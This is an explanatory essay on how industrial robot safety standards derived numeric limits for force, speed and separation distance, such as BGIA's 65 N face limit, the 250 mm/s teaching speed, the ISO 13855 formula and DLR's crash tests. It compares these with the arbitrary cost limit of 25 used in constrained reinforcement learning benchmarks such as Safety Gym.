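# How Engineering Standards Set Numeric Safety Limits, and What This Means for Specifying Costs in AI

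## What a safety limit and a cost each have to specify

A numeric safety limit is a value of a measurable quantity, such as speed, force or distance, that a machine must not exceed. Standards for industrial robots contain many such limits because the robots are strong enough to injure people working near them. Artificial intelligence researchers use a related number, called a cost, to represent how unsafe an AI system's action or output is. They keep this cost separate from the reward the system earns for doing its task. A cost limit caps the total cost that a trained system may accumulate on average.

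Recommendations for factories from the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (BGIA, 2009; revised February 2011) limit the force with which a robot may squeeze a person's face to 65 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019, the designers set the cost limit at 25.

A safety limit and a cost each have to specify what harm the number prevents, whom it protects, and what evidence supports it. We can answer all three questions for the 65 N limit, though some answers are better than others. BGIA wanted to rule out bloody wounds, fractures and anything above category 1, the mildest, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries. It wanted to protect healthy workers who were qualified for the task. Its evidence was a survey of the literature, and it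 called the results "orientation values" that future research might change.

The limit of 25 is harder to question in this way. It allows a simulated robot to spend, on average, 25 of the 1,000 time steps in each run doing something unsafe, such as bumping into a vase. Nobody can be hurt in the simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the limit as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting the researcher picks before training, and they give no reason for picking 25. A benchmark needs some fixed number so that people can compare algorithms, and 25 is adequate for that. But the same paper recommends limits on cost partly by appealing to engineering safety practice, where people expect to learn something about harm from a limit.

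### From a hazard to a number

The basic terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write safety requirements into standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a moving robot arm is a hazard even in an empty room. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends on how often people are exposed, whether something goes wrong, and how likely they are to get out of the way.

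The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. Experiments alone also can't set a limit, because somebody has to decide which injuries people will accept.

Risk assessment means identifying hazards and judging how severe and how likely the harm from each would be. A committee can do this itself for hazards it already knows, or leave it to the manufacturer. ISO/IEC treat this choice as critical for whoever drafts a standard. If the committee does the assessment, it can set a numeric limit; otherwise, the standard will mostly specify a procedure.

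A limit needs a harm endpoint, the particular outcome it is meant to prevent, such as the onset of pain, a bruise or a fracture. "Harm" alone is too broad to derive a force from. A squeeze can hurt without leaving a mark, and it can leave a mark with far less force than it takes to break a cheekbone. Two committees could therefore set very different limits from the same measurements if they chose different endpoints, without either making a mistake.

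A robot's controller can measure force but not bruising, so the committee limits force. Force is a proxy measure, a quantity that people limit because it is easier to measure than the harm itself. A proxy can miss differences in harm. For example, a padded plate and a screw head can both press with 65 N, but the screw head is much more likely to break the skin. BGIA therefore also limited pressure, to 20 N/cm² on the face. Dividing the 65 N force limit by this pressure limit gives an area of 3.25 cm². If the load is spread evenly over a smaller area, the pressure limit is stricter.

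The limit also depends on how long contact lasts. In clamping contact, which standards call quasi-static, the robot traps a body part so that it cannot move away. In impact contact, which standards call transient, the blow is short and the body part can recoil. BGIA allowed a higher force on the face for impact (90 N) than for clamping.

The last of these terms is the safety margin, the gap that a committee deliberately leaves between the limit and the level at which it expects harm. Suppose volunteers start to feel pain at 100 N on average, and the committee sets the limit at 80 N. The average volunteer has a margin of 20 N, but some may already feel pain at 70 N and so have no margin. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose threshold it is measured from. BGIA's table lists a limit for each of fifteen body regions but not the force at which injury begins there, so a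 reader cannot work out whether the 65 N limit includes a margin or how large it is.

### How an ISO standard comes about

Most well-known robot limits appear in documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO shares its procedures with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The procedures described below are from the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026); older robot standards went through earlier editions.

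A proposal for a new standard usually goes to a technical committee, which for robots is ISO/TC 299. The committee accepts it if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to supply experts. The experts join a working group. National bodies appoint most of them, but those appointees act in a personal capacity. The group writes a working draft, which then normally goes to the whole committee for comment as a committee draft.

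The committee's chair judges when there is consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important group of stakeholders. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. If that draft needs technical changes, they usually have another six weeks to vote on a final draft. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

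These votes show that most countries find a number acceptable. They are weaker evidence that the number is right, since a national body may vote for a force limit either because it has good data or because it has no better figure. A committee can explain the rationale for a standard's requirements in a Technical Report, an informative document that contains no requirements of its own. ISO/IEC list this as one of the purposes of such reports, but publishing one is optional, which is partly why the origin of a limit can be hard to trace.

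The Technical Specification falls between the report and the full standard. A committee can choose it when the subject is still developing or when, according to ISO's help pages, immediate agreement on a full standard is not possible. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but it can skip the committee draft and the enquiry vote, and it needs only a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week ballot for approval.

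ISO first published the best-known limits on robot contact in a technical specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually cited as ISO/TS 15066. It covers collaborative robots, which are industrial robots used where people may share the workspace while the robot moves. The contact limits are in an annex labelled "informative", and a note in the introduction describes the values for limiting power and force as "expected to evolve in future editions". According to The Robot Report, ISO moved the specification's requirements into a full standard in 2025, when it revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

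### Reward, cost and the limit d

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step *t* the system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. For a simulated robot, the state might include its position and the distance to nearby obstacles, the actions are commands to its motors, and the reward comes from getting closer to a goal. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, π, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

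Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost *c<sub>t</sub>*, and a ceiling on it. Ray and colleagues pose the problem like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here τ is one complete run, from step 0 to the last step *T*, and τ∼π means that the policy π produced it. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, which vary by chance. The cost limit is *d*. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most *d*. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps.

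The same *d* can mean different things depending on how the costs add up. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a successor to Safety Gym, allows several costs, each with its own limit, and multiplies a cost *t* steps in the future by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot that is unsafe at every step forever has a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a limit of 25 would let it be unsafe about a quarter of the time. Without discounting, the same limit over 1,000 steps would let it be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time.

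A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable level of safety directly, and the algorithm can adjust the penalty weight λ during training. The designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and train the agent on *r<sub>t</sub>* − λ*c<sub>t</sub>* with a fixed λ. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which λ will produce which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if λ is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

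That is a good argument for keeping the two signals separate. They also observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer, and that the cost limit *d* corresponds to this point. To set *d*, somebody has to know where that point lies, which is a question about harm that can't be answered from the formula.

A limit on expected total cost also treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. One robot might make 25 unsafe steps in every run, while another behaves perfectly in 39 runs out of 40 and is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. Both average 25 unsafe steps per run, so both meet a limit of 25. A force limit on a factory robot, by contrast, applies to every contact, so gentle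 contacts can't offset a dangerous one. Constrained reinforcement learning can express stricter rules like this. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total, on the average of the worst runs, and on the expected cost in each separate state, though they used the plain average in their own experiments.

Someone also has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that this approach only moves the problem of specifying safe behaviour into the cost function, where an error can still produce an unsafe agent. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human data, just as it can learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a human would stay useful whatever the robot is building. The second point seems right, but a cost of 1 for striking a human doesn't distinguish a brush on the sleeve from a broken jaw, and much of the work behind the robot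 limits went into drawing that distinction.

### Questions to put to each number

Seven questions apply equally to a force limit, a speed limit and a cost:

1. Which harm endpoint is it there to prevent?
2. Which quantity do people actually measure?
3. Whose data stand behind it?
4. Which part of the population does it protect?
5. How large is the margin, and from whose threshold does it start?
6. How does anyone test compliance?
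7. How does the number get revised?

The fourth is easy to overlook. BGIA made the plant physician responsible for deciding who was fit to work beside a robot, so its limits never had to cover a frail person or a child. ISO/IEC ask drafters to consider vulnerable consumers, such as those at greater risk because of their age or their physical or mental condition. They also note that a workplace can often control risks through training and protective equipment in ways that a home cannot. A limit from a car factory may therefore be wrong for a care home even if every measurement behind it was sound. In AI, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully include the human-centred constraints that matter when people and AI systems work together.

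A limit that looks exact on paper can be hard to test. To check forces, BGIA specified devices with springs as stiff as the body region being tested (75 N per millimetre for the face) and a measuring error of at most 1 per cent. For pressure, it acknowledged that no standardised instrument yet met its requirements, and told employers to estimate the pressure from the force and contact area in the meantime. In this one respect the benchmark does better than the factory, because the simulator counts every unsafe step without error.

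ISO/IEC now require a committee to review the first edition of a standard or a Technical Specification within five years. Each time the committee confirms the document, it can postpone the next review by up to twelve years. A number can stay the same for decades, but somebody has to review it. Benchmarks have no such review schedule. Ji and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 when they compared implementations of several algorithms in 2023.

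## Limits on speed and distance: the 250 mm/s rule and the separation formula

Since at least 1986, standards committees have kept the same speed limit, 250 mm/s, for an industrial robot while someone stands beside it to program it. In this job, called teaching, the operator uses a handheld control box, the teach pendant, to steer the arm to each point of the task and store the position. A fence can't protect the operator, who has to be close enough to see exactly where the tool is. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a factory that welded frames for computer cabinets, where the operator stood about 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle to reprogram the robot.

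### Three teaching speeds

In 1986 the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), the American trade body for robotics, published a safety standard that required every robot to have a slow speed at which no part moved faster than 25 cm/s. The robot also had to be designed so that no single foreseeable malfunction could push an axis past that speed. ISO proposed the same figure but applied it at the flange where the tool attaches to the arm. This limit is looser because a long tool can swing quickly while the flange barely moves.

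Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests products for safety, used a draft standard with a limit of 6 inches per second, about 15 cm/s. According to Helander and Karwan, UL based this limit on industry experience and foreign recommendations. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended that a robot slow automatically to 14 cm/s or less when the operator switched it to teaching. The operator could then choose another speed to suit the job, up to 50 cm/s. But the association also described 14 cm/s as an upper limit, which Helander and Karwan say leaves the reader with "some perplexity".

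According to *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment on people. Sugimoto and colleagues published that experiment in 1984. Their subjects were seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged". Each pressed a button on the teach pendant to make the robot rise. The robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed "advance" by mistake, and they had to release the button to stop it.

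They let go an average of 0.53 seconds after the robot began to move. Adding two standard deviations, to allow for slower people, gave 1.42 seconds. A robot moving at 14 cm/s travels just under 20 cm in that time (both American papers print 19.8 cm). The Japanese researchers suggested that an operator's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, for a good view of the work, so an arm moving at that speed would stop just short of the nearest face.

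Helander and Karwan's report gives the face distance as 20 to 30 mm, while the conference paper they wrote with Etherton gives it in centimetres. Centimetres must be right, because if the distance were only 30 mm, a robot moving at 14 cm/s would cover it in about 0.2 seconds, long before the average person let go of the button, and the experiment would be an argument against that speed.

The same sum works for the other speeds:

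| Teaching speed | Travel in 0.53 s (average reaction) | Travel in 1.42 s (slow reaction) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s (Japan) | 7.4 cm | 19.9 cm |
| 15.2 cm/s (UL) | 8.1 cm | 21.6 cm |
| 25 cm/s (RIA and ISO) | 13.3 cm | 35.5 cm |
| 50 cm/s (Japanese maximum) | 26.5 cm | 71.0 cm |

At 25 cm/s, the average person still stops the robot with some distance left. If someone takes 1.42 seconds to stop it, the robot travels 35.5 cm, far enough to hit their face from 30 cm away.

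The Japanese number is less secure than it looks, though. It comes from only eleven people, and the standard deviation of their reaction times must have been about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. Reaction times can't be negative, so a spread that wide means a few people were much slower than the rest. The usual rule that about 98 per cent of people fall below the average plus two standard deviations is unreliable here, because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve. The calculation also leaves out the distance the arm travels while braking after the operator releases the button. Still, the derivation specifies a harm endpoint (the arm touching the face), a group of people and an allowance for slow reactions. Anyone who doubted one of these could measure it again and correct the limit.

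### What the evidence says about 25 cm/s

Helander and Karwan call the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary". They say that members of an RIA committee and of the American advisory group to ISO's robot committee had recognised this.

The limit did have a purpose, which was to keep a robot that moved unexpectedly from travelling far enough to crush the programmer against a fixed object. In *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, Etherton (1987) presented 25 cm/s as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. Etherton, who worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, also co-authored the conference paper, which repeats the words "clearly arbitrary". The two positions are compatible, because a committee can know what a limit is for and still have no data that support choosing 25 over 20 or 30.

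Some data existed from three experiments that the Japanese researcher Nagamachi ran with students in a university laboratory, which Helander and Karwan summarise. In one, the arm moved at various speeds between 10 and 50 cm/s, and the students found that they could make corrections to the work only at speeds up to 20 cm/s. In another, they stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s, but only 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm/s. At those distances, the faster arm would have reached them in about 0.4 seconds and the slower arm in less than 0.1 seconds, which is too short for anyone to react. The students had less time to react to the slower arm because they stood so much closer to it.

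Nagamachi also had the robot drop a part and pause for up to four seconds, and asked the students how dangerous it would be to pick the part up. They judged pauses of three and four seconds completely safe at every speed. Nagamachi disagreed and thought the robot should have been off. Helander and Karwan are cautious about these results, since students in a laboratory may have felt encouraged to call the situation safe and working operators might judge it differently.

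Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth to a target 20 to 30 times. On three randomly chosen movements, the arm went past the target, and the men had to hit an emergency button. The arm moved at 15, 25, 35 or 45 cm/s.

The men reacted faster when the robot moved faster. Their average reaction time was about 400 milliseconds at 15 cm/s, 310 at 25 cm/s and 250 at 45 cm/s, probably because a quick overrun is easier to see. The arm overran by 6 cm at the lowest speed and 10.9 cm at the highest, so tripling the speed less than doubled the distance. Going from 15 to 25 cm/s added only about 1.5 cm.

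This weakens the case against 25 cm/s. The 35.5 cm in the table assumes that people take as long to react at 25 cm/s as at 14 cm/s. As a rough estimate, if the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds shortened in the same proportion as the pilot averages did between 15 and 25 cm/s, the robot would travel about 28 cm, within the range of 20 to 30 cm assumed for the face. The nine men had practised, knew that overruns were coming and had nothing else to do, whereas an operator teaching a robot is concentrating on the tool. Helander and colleagues say that the safety interpretation of their results "is difficult".

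Their theoretical model explains part of the difficulty. A person has to see the movement, decide that it is dangerous and then move a hand to the stop button. A robot moving at speed *v* reaches someone at distance *d* in time *d*/*v*, and the person gets hurt if seeing, deciding and moving take longer. The person also gets hurt if they wrongly decide that nothing is amiss, however much time they have. Helander and colleagues suggest that operators under pressure to keep the line moving may wait for stronger evidence of danger before pressing the button. A speed limit does little to prevent this, and a slow malfunction may even be easier to mistake for normal movement.

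### How the number lasted

ISO's 2006 robot standard changed the term "slow speed" to "reduced speed" but kept the speed at 250 mm/s. Fryman (2007), then the RIA's director of standards development, explains the change in *News About Changes in Robot Standards*. He thought the new term described the safety purpose more precisely. The United States had just adopted the ISO text when he wrote.

The 250 mm/s limit remains in ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the current standard that covers complete robot applications. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a discussion on the manufacturer Universal Robots' user forum, one user quotes the clause as limiting "accessible moving parts" to 250 mm/s, whereas the old ISO proposal limited only the flange. The user asked whether collaborative robots could ever go faster. Another replied that the clause only defines reduced speed for engineers who rely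 on it to control a risk, and that a risk assessment can justify a higher speed. Somebody else had run a padded gripper at 650 mm/s after a safety engineer measured the collision forces. These are users' interpretations, not an ISO ruling, but they suggest that people in the trade treat 250 mm/s as a default they can exceed if they have measurements to support a higher speed.

The best defence of the 25 cm/s limit is that the evidence does not clearly favour another number, and that a uniform limit is useful. Manufacturers can build the same speed into every controller, inspectors can check it with a simple measurement, and operators who move between robots know what to expect. A much lower limit would also slow the work and tempt people to bypass it. The Japanese guidance partly allowed for this by letting the operator raise the speed from 14 to 50 cm/s. A firm limit of 25 cm/s could well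 protect people better than a limit of 14 cm/s that they often override.

This is a good argument for some round number near 25 cm/s, but a less convincing one for using the same number on every robot. Helander and Karwan cite Engelberger's observation that people can keep a small robot in view more easily than a large one, and they contrast a robot that assembles watches with the large Cincinnati Milacron machine in the welding factory. These robots pose very different threats at the same speed. Since nobody derived 25 cm/s from a stated level of harm, it is also hard to say what evidence would show that it is too high.

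### A limit that engineers calculate

A distance limit can be a formula instead of a fixed value. ISO 13855 tells designers how far from a dangerous machine to put a safeguard such as a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces ISO's 2010 edition in full. The general formula is:

$$S = (K \times T) + C$$

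*S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger zone. *K* is the speed at which a person or body part approaches. *T* is the time between the safeguard detecting the person and the machine becoming safe, and *C* is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before it is detected.

ISO uses 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. Suppose a machine takes 0.25 seconds to stop, and its light curtain takes 0.03 seconds to respond and detects objects 30 mm wide. For a curtain this fine, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. At the arm speed, the distance is 2,000 × 0.28 + 128 = 688 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, ISO lets the designer recalculate with the walking speed, which gives 576 mm.

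A designer who uses faster brakes or a light curtain with finer resolution may put the curtain closer to the machine. A fixed distance would remove this incentive, and it would be too short for a machine with slow brakes.

ISO asks for at least ten measurements of the stopping time, *T*, and the designer has to use the greater of the longest measurement and the average plus three standard deviations. ISO explains that the average alone isn't enough because the machine would take longer than that half the time. The same objection applies to people's approach speed, yet *K* is a constant that designers don't have to measure.

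### Where 1.6 m/s comes from

The 1.6 m/s figure used in machine safety began as an estimate of maximum hand speed. The operator of a stamping press starts it by pushing buttons, which must be far enough away that the operator can't then reach into the press before it closes. In 1935 a researcher named Löbl measured five men, starting with their hands in a fixed position, and estimated the maximum hand speed at 1.6 m/s, according to Davis, Sesek and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, still used the figure when they wrote. Garnett (2017), in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*, adds that the RIA and the American National Standards Institute later adopted it for robots and other automated systems.

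Newer measurements do not support a single constant for hand speed. Davis and colleagues tested 60 students on a simulated press and found that the 95th percentile of hand speed was 1.51 m/s from the lower buttons but 2.83 m/s from the upper ones. Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, tested nine students and also found that hand speed depended on button position, with a substantial share of reaches exceeding 1.6 m/s. The two object to using an average speed because about half of all operators would be faster. ISO makes the same point about stopping times.

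In ISO 13855, the same 1.6 m/s is a walking speed. A standards manager at the sensor maker SICK traces the standard to a European one, EN 999 of 1998, in the company's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). The first ISO edition, *Safety of machinery* (2002), describes *K* as "derived from data on approach speeds" and has an annex on walking speeds and stride lengths. It notes that the data relate to people likely to be found in European countries.

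Later editions give less information about where the approach speeds come from. *Safety of machinery* (2008), a draft of the second edition circulated by the Danish standards body DS, simply assumes that people approach at 1,600 mm/s. In the final version of 2010, ISO describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The bibliography of that version lists a German study of how people reach over light curtains but no study of how fast people walk.

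The walking speed of 1,600 mm/s may be unrelated to Löbl's hand data, since the 2002 annex suggests that the European committee had its own walking data. But the 2010 edition also applies that speed to hands that leave a two-hand control.

Some people will walk faster than 1.6 m/s. The 2010 edition puts the 95th percentile for the length of two walking steps at about 1,900 mm. A person with strides that long reaches 1.6 m/s at about 100 steps a minute, which is an ordinary pace, so 1.6 m/s is a plausible speed for a tall person who is in no hurry.

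Decades of use are evidence, but they test the total distance *S*, which includes the allowance for reach, *C*. Someone who walks into a light curtain with their arms at their sides doesn't need that allowance. If few people get hurt, *K* may be right, or *C* may be making up for a *K* that is too low.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition, repeats the claim that the speeds are time tested. It still leaves out running, jumping and falling, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. ISO added extra distances for measurement error, a "dynamic" separation distance for mobile machines, and an annex that explains the formulae and values. The walking speed is still 1,600 mm/s, which is the value used with the new edition in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers.

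European machine designers have had a standard value for walking speed since the 1990s, but ISO's ergonomics committee has only now started work on a standard method for measuring it. The project summary, *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design*, warns that machinery may not stop in time if designers fail to allow for fast walkers. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because researchers have measured walking in different ways, which makes it difficult to determine a standard speed from their results.

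Reach can matter as much as walking speed. DGUV gives an example in which a camera system above a robot watches for people and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. Walking accounts for 480 mm of the required separation. If the system can detect only objects at least 70 mm wide, it may miss an arm, so the designer must add 850 mm for a full arm's reach, and the total is 1,450 mm. If it can detect objects 55 mm wide, the designer needs to allow only for the forearm and hand, and the total falls by 477 mm to 973 mm, a reduction almost equal to the walking distance.

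### A robot moving at 1 m/s

The same reasoning can apply continuously when robots share a space with people. In speed and separation monitoring, one of the four kinds of collaborative operation in ISO/TS 15066, sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below a limit called the protective separation distance. The specification's text, as reproduced by Certifico, describes this limit as the "shortest permissible distance" between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace.

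ISO adds up six distances:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*S<sub>h</sub>* is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. *S<sub>r</sub>* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S<sub>s</sub>* is how far it moves while braking. *C* again allows for reach. *Z<sub>d</sub>* and *Z<sub>r</sub>* are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer must assume the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

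In this example, a robot moves at 1 m/s straight towards a person. It needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The calculation allows 85 cm for reach, 5 cm for error in the person's position and 1 cm for error in the robot's. The last column shows the same calculation for a robot moving at 0.25 m/s, which the same braking force stops in 0.075 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation at 1 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
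|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 64 cm | 28 cm |
| Robot before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Robot while braking | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 15 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Reach | fixed | 85 cm | 85 cm |
| Error in the person's position | fixed | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Error in the robot's position | fixed | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| **Total** | | **180 cm** | **122.4 cm** |

The robot's movement accounts for only 25 of the 180 cm. Most of the rest comes from the person's walking and reach, so cutting the robot's speed by three-quarters shortens the distance by less than a third.

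The table also shows how much distance each assumption adds. If the person ran at 3 m/s, they would cover 120 cm instead of 64 cm, and the required distance would rise to 236 cm. At the permitted 180 cm, the runner's outstretched hand could therefore reach the robot while it was still moving, though their trunk probably could not, because the allowance for reach would cover the extra 56 cm.

An engineer can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With the same assumptions, the permitted speed is about 0.64 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and zero at 1.07 m. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories often run a robot at one constant speed that suits the worst possible collision, which makes every task take longer. Its framework uses deep learning to locate people, so the robot can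 speed up when they are far away. The formula allows for small errors in a person's position, but it has no term for a sensor failing to detect the person.

The formula could not replace the 250 mm/s rule either. An operator teaching a robot may have their face 25 cm from the arm, and at that distance the robot could not move under the formula. The fixed speed is for people who have to be close, and it relies on them to react in time. The separation distance relies on sensors and brakes, and it has a much clearer harm endpoint, which is the person touching a hazardous part while it is moving.

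If there is no contact, the committee doesn't need to know how much contact hurts. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 makes one small exception. Where the danger is crushing, a designer can treat the machine as safe 2 mm before it stops, because ISO regards 2 mm of compression as harmless to any part of the body except the head. In the same annex, ISO notes that no general machine safety standard was available for evaluating how forces affect the human body.

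## The first contact limits and the crash tests that questioned them

In 2006, ISO set numeric limits for robots working next to people in an edition of ISO 10218-1 that it has since withdrawn. According to *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009), a robot had to meet any one of three conditions: its tool or flange moved at no more than 0.25 m/s, its maximum dynamic power was no more than 80 W, or its maximum static force was no more than 150 N.

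The conditions allow different amounts of force. Power is force times speed, so a robot that pushes with 150 N while moving at 0.25 m/s delivers 37.5 W, while one that uses the full 80 W at that speed pushes with 320 N. If a robot qualifies by its speed alone, none of the three numbers limits its force, and a heavy machine could slowly press somebody against a wall as hard as its motors allow.

### Where 80 W and 150 N came from

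The 80 W figure has a precedent in Japan. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a history of the country's robot rules, Fujimori (藤森) describes an accident in July 1981 at a factory that made transport machinery. A worker was servicing equipment beside a robot when the robot's arm pressed into the worker's back and caused fatal internal injuries. The labour ministry surveyed factories the following year and found six robot accidents in 1981, five of which involved contact with the arm.

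In 1983 the ministry required employers to fence off a working robot, or take equivalent precautions, if touching it could endanger workers. It exempted machines with a drive motor rated at 80 W or less because it thought they were unlikely to hurt anyone. It also exempted some machines that only repeat one simple movement. Fujimori reports no experiment or calculation behind the 80 W limit.

If a machine has several motors, only the largest counts, according to the Japan Robot Association's summary of the law, *産業用ロボット関連法規(抜粋)* (2018). An arm with six 80 W motors would therefore qualify for the exemption. A motor's rating is also a poor guide to the force at the robot's hand, because gears trade speed for force. Ignoring friction, 80 W is enough to push with 800 N at 0.1 m/s. In 2014, three decades after the exemption, *The consideration on the safe work condition of industrial robots*,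 by Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, studied how much force a motor of about this size exerts on an operator.

ISO may have borrowed the figure from Japan's rule, which was 23 years older, but no known document connects the two. Japan also limited a different quantity, the motor's rated output, whereas ISO limited the robot's dynamic power.

The 150 N limit is even harder to trace. It may come from experiments that the Japanese researcher Yamada and colleagues published in 1996. They measured how much pressing people could tolerate and, according to Haddadin and colleagues, treated bodily pain as a suitable criterion for a safety limit. The experiments would have given ISO a specific harm to base the limit on and human data about it. But there is no record that the committee used them, or of any derivation of either 80 W or 150 N.

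Haddadin and colleagues say it is "clear" that the limits do not rest on biomechanical analysis. The second part of *The “DLR Crash Report”*, which they wrote with others, says only "presumably". "Presumably" fits the evidence better, because they inferred that there was no such analysis from the gap between ISO's limits and their own measurements. A committee that wanted to prevent pain could have studied the human body carefully and still chosen limits far below those measurements.

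### A measure borrowed from car crashes

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had developed a lightweight robot arm for direct contact with people. They took the arm to the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club (ADAC) to find out how badly it could injure someone. They reported the first results in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (2007).

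Car testers judge blows to the head mainly by the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which Versace proposed in 1971:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1<t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here *a*(*t*) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the start and end of a time window, in seconds. The expression in square brackets is the average acceleration over that window. The tester raises it to the power 2.5, multiplies the result by the length of the window, and picks the window that gives the highest value. In the version DLR used, the window can last up to 36 milliseconds.

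A steady acceleration of 100 *g* for 5 milliseconds gives an HIC of 0.005 × 100<sup>2.5</sup> = 500. Halving the acceleration to 50 *g* cuts the HIC to 88, because the exponent makes a violent blow count for much more than a moderate one of the same length.

That exponent comes from research on severe injuries. Researchers at Wayne State University dropped cadavers so that their foreheads struck hard surfaces, and recorded which combinations of acceleration and duration cracked the skull. They extended these results to longer blows using data from animals and human volunteers. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, associates an HIC of 650 with a 5 per cent chance of a serious head injury (grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale), and an HIC of 1,000 with a 20 per cent chance.

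When robotics researchers first borrowed the HIC, two papers from 2004, by Bicchi and Tonietti and by Zinn and colleagues, entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of *g*. One *g* is 9.81 m/s², so the mistake multiplies the HIC by 9.81<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 300. DLR simulated a collision with its light arm that had an HIC of 28.8. With the wrong units, the result would have been about 8,700, far into the range where car testers expect severe injury. Haddadin and colleagues corrected the error in 2007.

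### What happened to the dummies

The light arm weighed 14 kg and had a reach of 1.1 m. The researchers fitted it with a 1 kg impactor and drove it into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. Every measure they calculated for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of Euro NCAP's green band, its best rating.

They then let the arm hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and in the head at up to 1.5 m/s, and observed no injury. This supports the dummy results, though a single volunteer can't show how a frailer person would fare.

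The arm could detect a collision, but this did not reduce the impact on the dummy's head, because the impact ended within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could slow the arm enough. Padding helped because it changes the impact itself.

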